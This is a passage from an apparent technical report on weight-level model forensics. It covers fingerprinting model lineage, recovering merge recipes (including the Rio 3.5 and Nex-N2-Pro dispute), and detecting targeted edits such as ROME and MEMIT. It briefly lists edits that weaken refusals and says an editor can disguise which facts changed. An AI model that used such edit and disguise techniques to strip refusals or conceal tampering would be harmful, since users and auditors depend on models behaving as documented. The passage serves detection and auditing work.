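The low correlation doesn't prove independence by itself. The scaling factors that Sionic AI compared make up less than 0.0002% of Solar's weights, and reordering the residual stream would scramble them. But the original accusation relied on those same factors, and the correction removed its main support.

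A single comparison with Phi would have prevented the accusation. The background scores from unrelated pairs have to use the same measure on the same kind of weights, and they should include independent models with similar designs and training recipes, which are the most likely to score high by chance. The background also needs enough pairs. With only 50, an investigator can't distinguish a score that one unrelated pair in a hundred would reach from a score that only one in a million would reach.

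### Combining measures and withholding a verdict

Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool, modelDNA, on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed match. It prints the background distribution next to every score, and its strongest wording is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model. It compares a model with a database of 37 base models on four measures:

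- **Spread curves:** the correlation of the layer-by-layer standard deviations, as in the Pangu analysis.
- **Short lists:** the cosine between scaling factors and biases.
- **Sampled weights:** the cosine between about half a million entries per matrix, taken from the same positions in both models.
- **Singular values:** the correlation between the 32 strongest values in selected layers.

The first two closely resemble the measures behind the accusations against Huawei and Upstage, so much depends on how the tool combines them with the others. It uses a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

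p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄.

Each s is the average score on one measure, each w sets how much that measure counts, and b is a constant. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the w values and b to artificially generated families of models. They don't allow a negative w, so higher similarity can never lower the probability.

When a measure is unavailable, for instance because the matrices have different shapes, the tool fills in the average score for unrelated pairs. This lowers the probability for a true parent and child, so Bin Adil and Aamir aren't quite right that a missing measure never counts as evidence in either direction. Erring low is better than erring high for a tool meant to avoid false accusations.

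The tool reports a match if the probability is 0.90 or more, and classifies the model as a copy, a quantized copy, a fine-tune or a heavier continuation. It reports only that the evidence suggests a family connection if the probability is between 0.50 and 0.90. If two candidates from the same family are within 0.03 of each other, it reports a tie. The other possible verdicts are a likely merge, no match and insufficient evidence.

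To test the tool, Bin Adil and Aamir collected 15 models whose publishers had documented their parents, and compared each one with eight candidate parents. They set aside two models that they expected the tool couldn't judge. For the other 13, the true parent always ranked first. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest for any of the 107 unrelated pairs was 0.660. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no pair fell between 0.50 and 0.90, but the pair at 0.660 did. The tool's rules treat that score as suggestive evidence that the two models are related, although they aren't.

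Bin Adil and Aamir caution that the result means "no errors at this scale". The scale is small, and they had planned for 300 pairs. As in the AWM test, finding no false positives is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 3%. At that rate, a scan against all 37 bases would produce about one false match on average. Thirteen successes out of 13 are also compatible with a true success rate of only about 80%. They advise against relying on exact probabilities because they fitted the model to artificial data.

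The 107 pairs also exclude wrong parents from the right family. Zephyr, for example, is a fine-tune of Mistral-7B v0.1, but a match with v0.3 would not have counted as a false positive because those models are related. This is reasonable for a test of relatedness, but the false-positive figure doesn't measure how often the tool picks the wrong member of a family as the parent.

One of the two models set aside was SOLAR-10.7B, an older Upstage model with more layers than its parent. The tool returned "no match" and reported that the layer counts differed. Someone who read only "no match" could easily take it as evidence that the two models were unrelated.

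### Comparing outputs instead

Some tests compare models' outputs and don't need access to the weights. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried both weight and output comparisons on Nvidia's Nemotron models in *Models don't have passports*. Nemotron is a good test case because Nvidia documents that it built some of the models on Qwen, others on Llama and the rest on its own base models.

The weight-based tool, from Cisco, averages five similarity scores. The output-based tool, from the company VAIL, runs each model on the same fixed input and records the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. It then approximates the model's behaviour with a matrix and uses the sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues (the factors by which the matrix stretches certain directions) as a fingerprint. A chat service that returns only text wouldn't provide enough information for this method.

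For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family. They used the nearest 15 of 184 models for weights and the nearest 100 of 1,159 for outputs:

| Base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours by weights | Qwen share of neighbours by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
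| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the documented order. When Chang and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, an order this clear almost never appeared.

The approaches give different results for the models that Nvidia built on its own bases. These models had no more Qwen neighbours than expected when compared by weights, but about a third more when compared by outputs. Nvidia used Qwen models to generate some of its training data, so its models' outputs may resemble Qwen's even if they share no weights. Chang and colleagues consider this possible but can't rule out that differences between the two catalogues explain the result. If the training data is the cause, an output test can detect some effects of distillation that weight comparisons miss. For the same reason, it can't establish that one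 model contains another's weights. LLaMA and Llama 2, for instance, had very similar outputs although they were trained separately.

Neither method could reliably classify an individual model. The Qwen share measured from weights ranged from 7% to 33% both for the models built on Qwen and for those built on Nvidia's own bases. When models were compared by their outputs, at least one model built on Qwen had no Qwen model among its hundred nearest neighbours.

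The counting method may partly explain the low Qwen share. A Nemotron model built on Qwen counts as an Nvidia model when it appears as a neighbour. The weight catalogue has 22 such models, so they could fill many of one another's 15 neighbour places without adding to the Qwen share.

Chang and colleagues never accept statistical similarity alone as proof of descent. They also require official documentation, verification from checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis. This standard is sensible for neighbour counts but seems too strict for the permutation test, where a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ leaves no reasonable doubt that two models are related, although it doesn't show which came first.

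### Which model came first

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent and which is the child. Adding a third model doesn't solve the problem. If model B lies between A and C, developers could have trained B from A and then C from B, trained B from C and then A from B, or made both A and C from B. All three histories can produce the same distances.

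*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* introduces MoTHer, a method that uses extreme weights to infer which of two related models is the parent. It measures them by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. The weights −1, 1, −1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. Six zeros, a −2 and a 2 have the same standard deviation but a kurtosis of 4. In the researchers' experiments, kurtosis almost always rose during broad pretraining and fell during fine-tuning on narrower data. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent.

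MoTHer first groups models into families by the distances between their weights. Within each family, it looks for the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links that contradict the kurtosis rule. On four collections of 105 vision models that the researchers had trained, it recovered between 83% and 100% of the links with the correct direction.

MoTHer requires the user to specify what kind of training each model received. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers reversed the kurtosis rule because each version was a broader continuation of an earlier one. MoTHer then identified all but one link correctly. Without the reversal, the rule would have favoured the wrong direction. An investigator who doesn't know how a disputed model was trained can't be sure whether to reverse the rule.

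*Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that kurtosis often failed on real collections and used upload dates instead. In more than 400,000 documented relationships, the parent was uploaded first 99.73% of the time. The paper's new method correctly identified parents for 79% of models in a Qwen family, 80% in a Llama family and 85% in a Stable Diffusion family. MoTHer's figures were 33%, 19% and 51%.

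Much of the improvement comes from knowing how people use Hugging Face. For example, 99.41% of quantized models have no documented children, so the method assumes that no quantized model has any. Without this rule, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%.

Upload dates are less useful in a dispute. The 99.73% figure covers relationships that uploaders disclosed, and an uploader who hides a parent may behave differently. A company can also train a model long before publishing it.

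Distance can also mislead when two models are siblings. Suppose two fine-tunes each moved a distance a from their parent, and the cosine between their changes is c. The distance between the fine-tunes is then

d = a√(2 − 2c),

which is less than a whenever c is above 0.5. Above that point, each fine-tune is closer to its sibling than to its parent, and a method that links nearest neighbours will mistake one sibling for the other's parent. Laya's fine-tunes, with a cosine of about 0.45, came close to this.

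In the MoTHer experiments, three runs that differed only in their random seed stayed closer to the parent than to each other. But Horwitz and colleagues found that fine-tunes of the same parent with slightly different settings can be closer to each other than to the parent. They use the models' dates to distinguish such siblings from successive checkpoints of one run, where models saved at about the same time have similar weights. This pattern is weaker among siblings. If the parent isn't public and only two models are available, the distance between their weights alone can't show whether they are siblings or parent and child.

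The direction is much clearer when a modification destroys information. Once a model's weights have been rounded to a coarse grid, nobody can recover the exact original values from them, so the coarser copy is almost certainly the later one. *Stemma*, a research prototype, uses this to infer direction after quantization and pruning, and also looks for added vocabulary. It was right about all seven such pairs in a test built from 20 checkpoints, but gave no answer for the three pairs that differed only by supervised fine-tuning, LoRA or continued pretraining.

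Seven pairs is a tiny test, but the tool had good reason to abstain on the others. Instruction tuning changed the norm of the weights, an obvious alternative clue, in opposite directions for two known parents. The norm shrank by about 1.7% from Qwen2.5-0.5B to its instruction-tuned version, but grew by about 1.1% from SmolLM2-135M to its instruction-tuned version.

Records from training can settle questions of parentage that the finished weights can't. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider somebody who wants credit for a successful model and presents a copy of its grandparent as its parent. A relatedness test would find a real match and appear to support the false claim. Their proposed check uses the claimed parent's weights from before its training. It assumes that the hosting platform has kept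 those weights where the claimant can't alter them, but few public models come with such a record.

### Copying without credit

Proof that one model descends from another isn't proof of wrongdoing. Nvidia openly names Qwen as the base of many Nemotron models. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to modify and redistribute the model if they keep the required notices. If Huawei did build Pangu from it, the complaint would be that Huawei gave no credit and claimed to have trained Pangu from scratch, not the reuse itself.

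An investigator therefore has to compare the weights with what the developer said about them. modelDNA warns of a contradiction only if the uploader named a parent and the weights strongly indicate a different one. An empty parent field never triggers the warning, which protects careless uploaders but lets anyone who copies a model avoid the warning by leaving the field blank.

Bin Adil and Aamir mention two older cases in which outsiders exposed false claims. In June 2024, outsiders found that the Llama3-V project had copied much of its model from another one, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The promoters of Reflection-70B, released that September, openly described it as a fine-tune but also claimed it was a breakthrough. That claim was discredited after community members compared the model's weights with those of other models.

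## Recognising a merge and recovering its recipe

An investigator examining a merged model will want to know which parent models its maker combined and in what proportions. The weights often contain good evidence of both, because most merging methods are simple arithmetic that an investigator can reverse.

### The arithmetic of merging

The simplest method, linear merging, takes a weighted average of two models A and B:

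M = αA + (1 − α)B.

α is A's mixture weight. If α is 0.6, every weight in the merge M is 60% of A's value plus 40% of B's.

Task arithmetic starts from the base model P that the parents share and adds a multiple of each parent's weight difference:

M = P + λ₁(A − P) + λ₂(B − P).

The multiples don't have to add up to 1, and a maker can use a negative multiple to subtract what a fine-tune learned. Collecting the terms gives the base a mixture weight of 1 − λ₁ − λ₂, so the mixture weights of all three models add up to 1. For example, if the multiples are 0.7 and 0.5, the base's mixture weight is −0.2.

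Spherical interpolation, or slerp, moves from one parent to the other along an arc:

M = [sin((1 − t)θ) A + sin(tθ) B] / sin θ.

Here θ is the angle between the parents, and t runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). A linear merge of two weight vectors with equal norms has a slightly smaller norm than either, and slerp avoids this shrinkage. For fine-tunes of the same base, the two methods give nearly the same result. If the cosine of θ is 0.99, θ is about 8 degrees, and a halfway slerp gives each parent a mixture weight of 0.5013, compared with 0.5 in a linear merge.

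TIES and DARE, two popular additions, alter the parents' weight differences before combining them. DARE sets randomly chosen entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. At a density of 0.6, it keeps 60% of the entries and divides them by 0.6, so a difference of 0.03 becomes either 0.05 or 0, and the average is still 0.03.

TIES is a merging method for parents whose changes to a weight have opposite signs. It discards each parent's smallest changes, chooses the sign with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. If one parent's change to a weight is +0.04 and the other's is -0.02, plain averaging gives +0.01 and TIES gives +0.04.

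Bin Adil and Aamir argue that TIES and DARE make a merge noisier without biasing the mixture weights an investigator recovers from it. This holds for DARE, whose errors are random and average out, but may not hold for TIES, which always favours the larger change.

### Three models on a line

Subtracting B from both sides of the formula for a linear merge gives

M − B = α(A − B).

The merge therefore differs from B in the same direction as A does, but by less, and the ratio of the two differences is the same in every matrix. For example, if A = (1.10, 1.80), B = (1.00, 2.00) and M = (1.06, 1.88), then A − B is (0.10, −0.20) and M − B is (0.06, −0.12). Both entries give a ratio of 0.6, so M is 60% A and 40% B.

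Real merges rarely fit perfectly, so an investigator chooses the α that gives the smallest squared error. That α is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of M − B and A − B, divided by the squared norm of A − B. In the example it is 0.03/0.05, or 0.6 again.

Suppose the maker then trained the merge a little, which moved it to (1.08, 1.88). The best α is now 0.64, and the cosine between M − B and A − B has dropped from 1 to 0.992. One minus the square of the cosine is the fraction of the squared difference between M and B that the merge formula doesn't account for, here about 1.5%. A small change in one weight shifts α noticeably in this example because there are only two weights, but training in an unrelated direction would hardly affect α across millions of weights.

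The cosine matters more than α, because the fit produces an α even when nobody merged anything. For three unrelated models with equal norms, α is 0.5, which looks like an even blend, but the cosine is also only 0.5. In a true linear merge, the cosine is close to 1. If two fine-tunes changed a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in unrelated directions, the cosine between their changes is typically within about 0.00024 of zero, so a value of 0.98 would be about 4,000 standard deviations from chance.

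### Rio 3.5

A public dispute in June 2026 depended on this calculation. IplanRio, the municipal IT company of Rio de Janeiro, had released Rio 3.5 Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights. IplanRio described the model as "post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B" in the original model card, which is preserved in Manusagents' *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, a copy of the release. In the acknowledgements, which survive in FriendliAI's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, IplanRio thanked Alibaba's Qwen team and the researchers behind SwiReasoning, a method for running reasoning models.

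On 14 June, the GitHub user 00INDEX posted an issue on behalf of the Shanghai lab Nex-AGI, which had fine-tuned the same Qwen model to make Nex-N2-Pro. 00INDEX wrote that Rio was an entry-by-entry merge of Nex-N2-Pro with the original Qwen, and that Nex-AGI had found no evidence that IplanRio had trained anything. 00INDEX also accused IplanRio of presenting the model as original. That was not quite fair, since the model card had credited Qwen, though it had not mentioned Nex.

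AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy* (2026) gives the values that Nex-AGI obtained by fitting Rio − Qwen to Nex − Qwen. The last column follows from the cosines:

| Part of the model | Mixture weight of Nex | Cosine | Unexplained part of the squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.571 | 0.993 | 1.4% |
| Output head | 0.574 | 0.991 | 1.8% |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 | 2.8% |
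| Linear attention (a cheaper variant) | about 0.586 | 0.984 | 3.2% |

According to the issue's opening text, reposted in *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026), the match held in every matrix of all 60 layers, "to thousands of standard deviations". The cosines imply roughly that level of significance for matrices of this size. Separate training seems very unlikely to have produced these cosines. Even Laya's fine-tunes, which shared a recipe and most of their training examples, had an average cosine of only 0.42 between their changes.

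The headline recipe of 0.6 and 0.4 is a rounded version of these results. Nex-AGI called the recipe exact in a post on X, but its own fit for the experts was 0.571 ± 0.0016, below 0.6. The fits for attention are higher than the fit for the experts by about nine times that margin of error, so no single mixture weight fits the whole model exactly. IplanRio may have used slightly different proportions for different parts, or changed the weights a little after merging.

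The unexplained 1.4% to 3.2% is a share of the squared difference between Rio and Qwen. Measured as a distance, it is 12% to 18% of the gap between them. Rounding could account for all of it. Saving a merge in bfloat16 moves the weights by roughly 0.15% of their norm, which would leave a remainder of this size if Nex-AGI's fine-tuning had moved Qwen's weights by about 1.4% to 2.2%. The remainder could also include the effect of light training by IplanRio. So the fit shows that merging produced nearly all of the difference from Qwen, but finding "no evidence of any training" does not rule training out.

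An investigator with all three checkpoints could also subtract the best-fitting merge from Rio and examine the remainder. Rounding errors should look like noise spread over the whole matrix, while a LoRA update would probably show up as a few dominant singular values. If somebody found the exact recipe and the program that IplanRio had used, repeating the merge might reproduce the file bit for bit, which would rule out any training after the merge.

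As a second line of evidence, Nex-AGI removed the built-in instruction that told the model it was Rio, then asked the model 120 questions about its identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none. Training a model on text written by Nex-N2-Pro could produce a similar result, so these answers alone would not have proved that Rio contained Nex's weights.

According to AkitaOnRails, IplanRio changed the model card about an hour after the accusation and removed many of the weight files. The corrected card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, says that the developers merged Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen and then applied on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a student model's training on answers the student generates. In the card, the developers say they published the merged base instead of the final, distilled model because of an "incorrect upload", apologise, and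 promise to upload the right one.

The company also confirmed the merge in a statement to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo. It attributed the missing credit to human error and said that its schedule had included distillation after the merge (Gonçalves, 2026, *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*).

After these admissions, both sides agreed that the published model was a merge of Nex and Qwen. The exact proportions still rested on Nex-AGI's analysis, which neither AkitaOnRails nor tarruda reran. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, tarruda's quantized copy of the model, credits both parents.

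It was impossible to tell from the weights whether the upload was a mistake. IplanRio would have published a merge with almost no further training if it had picked the wrong folder, but also if no distilled model existed. The weights also could not show whether somebody had left out Nex's name on purpose, or which version of the model had earned the benchmark scores on the original card. To check the developer's account, an outsider would need the distilled model. Subtracting the merge's weights from the distilled model's would show whether the distilled model came from the merge, and how far the extra training had moved it.

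The arithmetic doesn't even establish which model came first. If Rio lies on the line from Qwen to Nex, then Nex lies on the line from Qwen through Rio, 1.75 times as far from Qwen as Rio is. In principle, Nex-AGI could have produced its model by scaling up Rio's changes to Qwen. The three sets of weights alone can't rule this out, but IplanRio's admission does.

The merge itself was allowed, because both parents have the Apache 2.0 licence. But the Rio card declared only the MIT licence and didn't mention Nex, which AkitaOnRails considers a possible breach of the Apache licence's notice requirement. Nex-AGI also suggested that mixing in Qwen might have made its model worse. tarruda disagrees, having found that Rio reasons more briefly than Nex-N2-Pro with similar results and doesn't get stuck in loops, but describes this as anecdotal.

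### Fitting several parents at once

Nex-AGI had a specific pair of parents in mind and access to all three complete checkpoints. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, can estimate the mixture weights for a longer list of candidates from small samples of their weights. The sampled positions are the same in every model, and a linear merge mixes the parents entry by entry, so the sample from the merge is the same mixture of the parents' samples. If y is the merge's sample and x₁, x₂ and so on are the candidates', then

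y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

The tool chooses the mixture weights that make the squared error as small as possible. It requires the mixture weights to add up to 1. The reason is easiest to see by writing each parent as the shared base plus its own change, A = P + a and B = P + b. A mixture of the two is then

αA + βB = (α + β)P + αa + βb.

In an ordinary merge, α and β add up to 1, because each parent contains the whole base and so does the merge. If they added up to 0.9, the merge would contain only nine-tenths of the base, and nearly all its weights would be about 10% too small. For a merge made with task arithmetic, the coefficients add up to 1 only if the list of candidates includes the base.

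Bin Adil and Aamir emphasise a second reason. Parents with a cosine of 0.99 or more are almost the same list of numbers, and without the constraint, they write, the fit returns noise. With it, they can subtract one model, x₀, from all the others and fit only the differences:

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

If x₀ is the base, these are the parents' weight differences from it, which are usually nearly at right angles to each other and therefore easy to tell apart. For two parents, this is the equation Nex-AGI used.

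The constraint probably improves precision less than they suggest. For two parents with equal norms, a cosine of 0.99 and purely random errors in the merge, the standard least-squares formulas show that dropping the constraint raises the variance of the estimated mixture weight by only about 0.5%. The constraint's main benefit is that the fitted numbers are the proportions of a recipe.

Any fine-tune of the same base already closely resembles the merge, so a good fit alone isn't evidence of merging. modelDNA therefore compares the best mixture with the best single candidate. The *gain* is the fraction of the single candidate's error that the mixture removes. A perfect merge has a gain near 1, and modelDNA labels a model a merge if its gain is at least 0.30. If error is measured as squared distance, Nex-AGI's figures for Rio correspond to gains of about 0.94 to 0.98.

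### Two published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on merges whose makers had published the exact settings. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp is a spherical merge of two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, in proportions that vary by layer. For the attention matrices, its maker set the interpolation value to 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 at five evenly spaced depths and filled in the layers between them. For the small networks within the layers, the maker swapped the two parents' shares, so the values were 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

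Fitting each layer separately recovered both curves. The fitted values correlated with the published ones at 0.999 for attention, where no layer was off by more than 0.048, and at 0.970 for the small networks. The only visible error in the small networks was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical. Practically any mixture of them gives the same result there, so no method could recover the proportions.

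The fit to the whole model is much less informative. It gave mixture weights of 0.644 and 0.356, although both published curves average about 0.5. The matrices in which the parents differ most dominate the fit, and the first parent happened to have more influence in those. The gain was 0.78, below the 1 of a perfect merge, presumably because a single pair of mixture weights can't reproduce proportions that change from layer to layer. An investigator with only this result would correctly conclude that NeuralPipe is a merge but would get its recipe wrong.

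As a check, the tool also fits the short lists of scaling factors separately. For NeuralPipe, their results differed from those for the large matrices, and the tool flagged this. The difference was real, because the maker had merged those lists half and half in every layer.

Monarch-7B is a harder test because its maker combined three closely related fine-tunes with both DARE and TIES. The recovered recipe is still very close to the published one:

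| Model | Published mixture weight | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second parent | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third parent | 0.30 | 0.291 |
| Base | 0 | −0.01 |

Despite this, modelDNA labelled the result ambiguous, because the gain was only 0.219. Much of the remaining error came from DARE. At a density of 0.6, its random deletions add noise with about two-thirds of the squared norm of each parent's change. No choice of mixture weights can remove that noise, since it depends on which entries DARE deleted. The parents' similarity probably lowered the gain further, because when parents are similar, one alone fits the merge fairly well and a mixture can improve the fit less.

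The similarity also makes it harder to estimate how much each parent contributed. The changes in two of the parents had a correlation of 0.987, above the 0.95 at which the tool warns that the split is unreliable. If their changes are equally large, these parents are only 16% as far from each other as each is from the base. Random errors then affect the split between them about nine times as much as they would for parents with unrelated changes. With about half a million sampled entries for each kind of matrix, most of these errors seem to have averaged out, as no mixture weight was wrong by more than 0.011. If two parents were identical, their separate weights could not be recovered from a sample of any size.

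Monarch is weaker evidence about TIES. Changes as similar as those of its parents rarely have opposite signs, so TIES's main step, which resolves sign conflicts, had little effect on this merge. Parents trained for very different tasks would have far more sign conflicts, which might make the recovered mixture weights less accurate.

Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would certify Monarch, but Bin Adil and Aamir decided against it because some unmerged models have gains of about 0.25.

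### A fine-tune that looks like a merge

These false positives are sibling fine-tunes. Bin Adil and Aamir attribute the gains to chance improvements from adding an irrelevant second parent. A more specific explanation is geometric. Put the base at (0, 0, 0) and three unrelated fine-tunes at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from the third fine-tune is 2 to either of the others but 1.5 to the point halfway between them, so mixing two models unrelated to the third removes 25% of the error.

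The mixture fits better only because averaging the two siblings cancels part of what each one learned and moves the result towards the base. Adding the base to the candidates should therefore expose the mistake. In this example, the squared distance to the base is 1, and no mixture of the three candidates gives a smaller distance.

A model trained on the data of both candidates would be harder to tell apart from a merge. Suppose its change from the base has a cosine of 0.42 with each candidate's change, the average for Laya's repeated runs, and all three models moved equally far from the base. If the two candidates' changes are unrelated to each other, the gain is 0.43, or 0.35 with the base included. The tool would call the model a merge at either value, although its maker combined datasets rather than weights.

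Merges that somebody trained further fall in the same range, at around 0.4 according to Bin Adil and Aamir. For an equal merge of two parents that each moved a distance of 1 in unrelated directions, the gain after further training over a distance e is

gain = 0.5 / (0.5 + e²),

as long as the new change is unrelated to both parents. It drops to 0.40 when e is 0.87, and below the threshold of 0.30 when e exceeds 1.08. The merge thus becomes difficult to certify once the later training has moved it slightly further than its parents had moved. The fitted mixture weights should still be close to 0.5 each. A gain of 0.4 therefore can't distinguish such a model from one trained on both parents' data, and the investigator would need the developer's records or an earlier checkpoint.

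### When a parent is missing

The fit can attribute a model's weights only to the candidates on the list. If the investigators of Rio had compared it with Qwen alone, it would have looked like an ordinary fine-tune, which is what its model card claimed. A merge of a base with one of its fine-tunes is the base plus a smaller version of the same change, and a small change is not unusual. An ordinary modelDNA scan would also miss such a merge, because it suggests a merge only when a model matches candidates from different families.

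AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch, shows how a missing parent can distort a recipe. When Bin Adil and Aamir supplied Monarch and two decoys, the tool gave Monarch a mixture weight of 1.000 and correctly reported a single parent. When they replaced Monarch with Monarch's own parents, the tool split the weight among those parents, giving one of them 0.44. The gain was too low for the tool to label the model a merge, but the mixture weights still looked like a recipe, even though they reflected what AlphaMonarch had inherited from its grandparents.

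An investigator who knows the base can look for missing parents by subtracting its weights from those of the merge and each candidate, then measuring the cosine similarity between the two differences. If two parents changed the base by the same amount in unrelated directions, an equal merge of them has a similarity of about 0.71 with each. With ten such parents the similarity is still 0.32, while unrelated fine-tunes score near zero. A high score doesn't prove that a candidate is a parent, since a sibling trained on similar data would also score well. The comparison can narrow the list of candidates before the fit, but it can't find a parent that its developer never published.

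### Layers stacked from several models

Some makers stack whole layers from two or more models instead of averaging weights, often producing a model with more layers than any of its parents. People who merge models call the results "frankenmerges". They have no mixture weights to recover, and, as with SOLAR-10.7B, layers in the same position no longer correspond, so subtracting them gives a meaningless result. modelDNA rejects models whose number of layers has changed.

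Recovering the recipe of such a model means finding where each layer came from. If the maker copied the layers without training them afterwards or converting their number format, the investigator can find the source by searching the candidates' layers for bit-for-bit matches. If the maker trained the layers further, the investigator can compare every layer of the new model with every layer of each candidate, as Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues did to find the layers that Meta kept in Llama 3.2-3B. Their test can identify the model family and the original layer's position, but it may not identify which fine-tune of a base model the layer came from. Fine-tunes of the same base have nearly identical layers, and the later training may have changed a layer by more than those fine-tunes differ from each other.

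## Traces of targeted edits

Fine-tuning and merging usually change weights throughout a model, whereas a targeted edit may change only one matrix out of several hundred. With the exact base model, an investigator can spot such an edit easily, because subtracting one checkpoint from the other leaves zeros everywhere else. It is harder to work out what the edit does, or to detect it without the base model.

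### Telling an edit from a light fine-tune

It helps to look at which matrices changed, the rank of the change in each, and whether the same output direction recurs from layer to layer. Output directions are comparable across layers because every layer adds to the same residual stream. These are the patterns to expect:

| Modification | Matrices changed | Rank of each change | Same output direction across layers? |
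|---|---|---|---|
| Edit of one fact | One or a few | 1 | Possibly, in the edited layers |
| Edit of 100 facts at once | A few | About 100 | No single direction |
| Edit that weakens refusals | Many | Often 1 | Often |
| Rank-one LoRA | Usually many | 1 | Not normally |
| Light full fine-tune | Nearly all | High | No |

Targeted edits and fine-tuning are not sharply distinct. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) describes the main family of fact edits as a special type of fine-tuning. In these edits, gradient descent finds the internal values that make the model give the new answer, and a least-squares calculation then adjusts a matrix to produce them. A rank-one LoRA confined to one matrix and trained on one fact could leave the same kind of weight difference.

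### Why one fact leaves one singular value

Suppose somebody wants a model to complete "The chancellor of Germany is" with a new name. Inside one of the model's layers, a list of numbers k, called the key, represents the subject of the sentence. A matrix W turns the key into Wk, which helps determine the answer. The edit has to change that result by a chosen amount r while disturbing other text as little as possible. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, give the formula that the editing method ROME uses:

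ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse steers the change away from inputs common in such text. The numerator is a column vector times a row vector and the denominator is a single number, so the change has rank 1 whichever fact is edited.

For example, let k = (1, 2) and r = (0.4, 0.2), and let C have rows (1, 0) and (0, 4). Then kᵀC⁻¹ is (1, 0.5), the denominator is 2, and the rows of ΔW are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.05). Multiplying ΔW by k gives (0.4, 0.2), which equals r as intended. Both rows are multiples of (2, 1), so ΔW has only one nonzero singular value, 0.25. In a full-sized matrix, the edit would likewise leave one large singular value, plus many tiny ones if the saved weights were rounded.

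MEMIT and AlphaEdit can change many facts at once and spread the change over several weight matrices. Sun and colleagues show that the rank of the difference between the edited and base matrices then generally equals the number of edited facts, so an investigator who has the base model can count them.

### Finding the fact by comparison with the base

In the example, the rows of ΔW point along (2, 1), although the subject's key is (1, 2). Multiplying by C corrects the direction, giving ΔWC the rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.2), which point along the key. An investigator can then run a list of candidate subjects through the base model and find the one whose key is closest to this direction.

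Sun and colleagues tested this method on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B after batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits. On average, it found between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects. With 100 edits, comparing the two models' outputs found between 43% and 96%.

Recovering the rest of the fact was harder. For each subject, Sun and colleagues looked for the question on which the model's uncertainty about the next word had dropped most. In CounterFact, a collection of false statements designed for testing edits, the top-ranked question was correct for 35% to 57% of MEMIT edits, and the correct question was in the top 20 for at least 94%. In a question-answering collection, the top-ranked question was correct for 4% to 40%. Once investigators have the question, they can get the old answer from the base model. Using only the top-ranked question, the whole procedure recovered the old answer for 7% to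 35% of edits in batches of 100.

All this requires the right base model, knowledge of the editing method, and lists of candidates that include the true subject and question. An editor can also disguise the subjects by mixing unrelated ones into the update. With 100 edits, this worsened the true subjects' average rank from 51 (almost perfect) to 394. But the difference between the edited and base weights still has a low matrix rank, so the disguise hides which facts changed but not that the model was edited.

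The same procedure could help distinguish a fact edit from a rank-one LoRA. If the recovered direction closely matches one subject's key, a fact edit is the better explanation, although a LoRA trained only on that subject might match it too.

### When the base is missing

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify and undo edits using only the edited weights. They mostly studied single facts inserted with ROME.

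A rank-one edit adds a multiple of the same vector to every row of a matrix. If most of the multiples have the same sign, the rows become more alike. In GPT2-XL, the average cosine similarity between rows rose from 0.00009 to between 0.0055 and 0.018, depending on the type of fact, which made the edited matrix easy to pick out. In Llama 3 8B, about half the rows moved in one direction and half in the other, and the average did not rise.

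A different test also worked on Llama 3, though less clearly than on GPT-J. Youssef and colleagues removed the components with the largest singular values from a matrix one by one and counted how many different continuations the model wrote for the same text. In Llama 3, the average was 1.84 for edited matrices and 1.36 for unedited ones, compared with 2.46 and 1.37 in GPT-J. They report averages but not error rates, so it is unclear how many unedited models the test would flag. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a neural network to find the weights that fine-tuning modified, and halves the error of earlier networks of this type, but only on small-scale models.

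To identify the inserted answer, Youssef and colleagues put 600 edited matrices with known answers into a model, one at a time, and trained another part of the model to output the answer. They then tested it on matrices it had not seen. To restore the old answer, they simply deleted the strongest singular pieces of the edited matrix. These are the results for ROME, using the number of deleted pieces that restored the most answers:

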